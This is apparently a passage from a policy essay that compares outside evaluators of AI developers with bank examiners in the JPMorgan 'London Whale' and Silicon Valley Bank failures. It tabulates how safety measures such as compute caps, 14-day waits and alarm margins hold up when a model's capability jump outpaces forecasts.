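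OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

Legal power hasn't always been enough in banking either. In early 2012 a London trading office of JPMorgan broke its VaR limit, and the bank switched to a new model that roughly halved the office's VaR. The office went on to lose at least $6.2 billion. A US Senate investigation, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), found that the bank had told its examiners about the broken limit and the new model, and that the examiners hadn't challenged the bank. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 unresolved findings from Federal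 Reserve supervisors. The Fed's own 2023 review, led by Barr, concluded that the supervisors had seen many of the problems but hadn't pushed hard enough for changes.

In both cases the examiners had the information they needed and were slow to use it. METR can at least publish its concerns, whereas bank examiners' findings are normally confidential. Publication can put pressure on a company that cares about its reputation, but it has little effect if the company would rather accept bad press than fall behind. False alarms do fairly little harm, because the company can answer a mistaken concern with evidence.

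### When the forecast is wrong

Suppose a developer expects normal progress, but the pace doubles and its next model also jumps by 12 months. With tests three months apart, the model can gain 18 months between two tests. The repairs would perform very differently:

| Repair | What happens |
|---|---|
| Ten-month margin, based on the largest past jump | The model may pass both the alarm and the threshold before the next test |
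| Designed scenario | Preparations are ready if the scenario was at least this severe |
| Reverse stress test | The developer knew that a jump this large would defeat its safeguards, which helps only if it changed them |
| Limit on estimated risk | The estimate was too low, so the developer may go ahead |
| Cap on computing power | The cap still applies and slows the next model |
| 14-day wait | The wait still applies to this model |
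| Inside examiners | They see the results at about the same time as the company and can report them |

People still use forecasts when they set a cap or choose the length of a wait, as they did in the arguments over 14, 60 and 90 days. If the forecast is wrong, the rule still applies but protects less than they hoped. A margin between an alarm and a threshold can fail completely, because a model that passes both at once leaves no warning time.

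The rules that don't need a correct forecast are also currently too weak to do the job alone. If the developer in the example needs four months to protect its new model properly, a 14-day wait gives it about an eighth of that time. Examiners could report the shortfall, but at Anthropic and OpenAI they couldn't require the company to wait longer.
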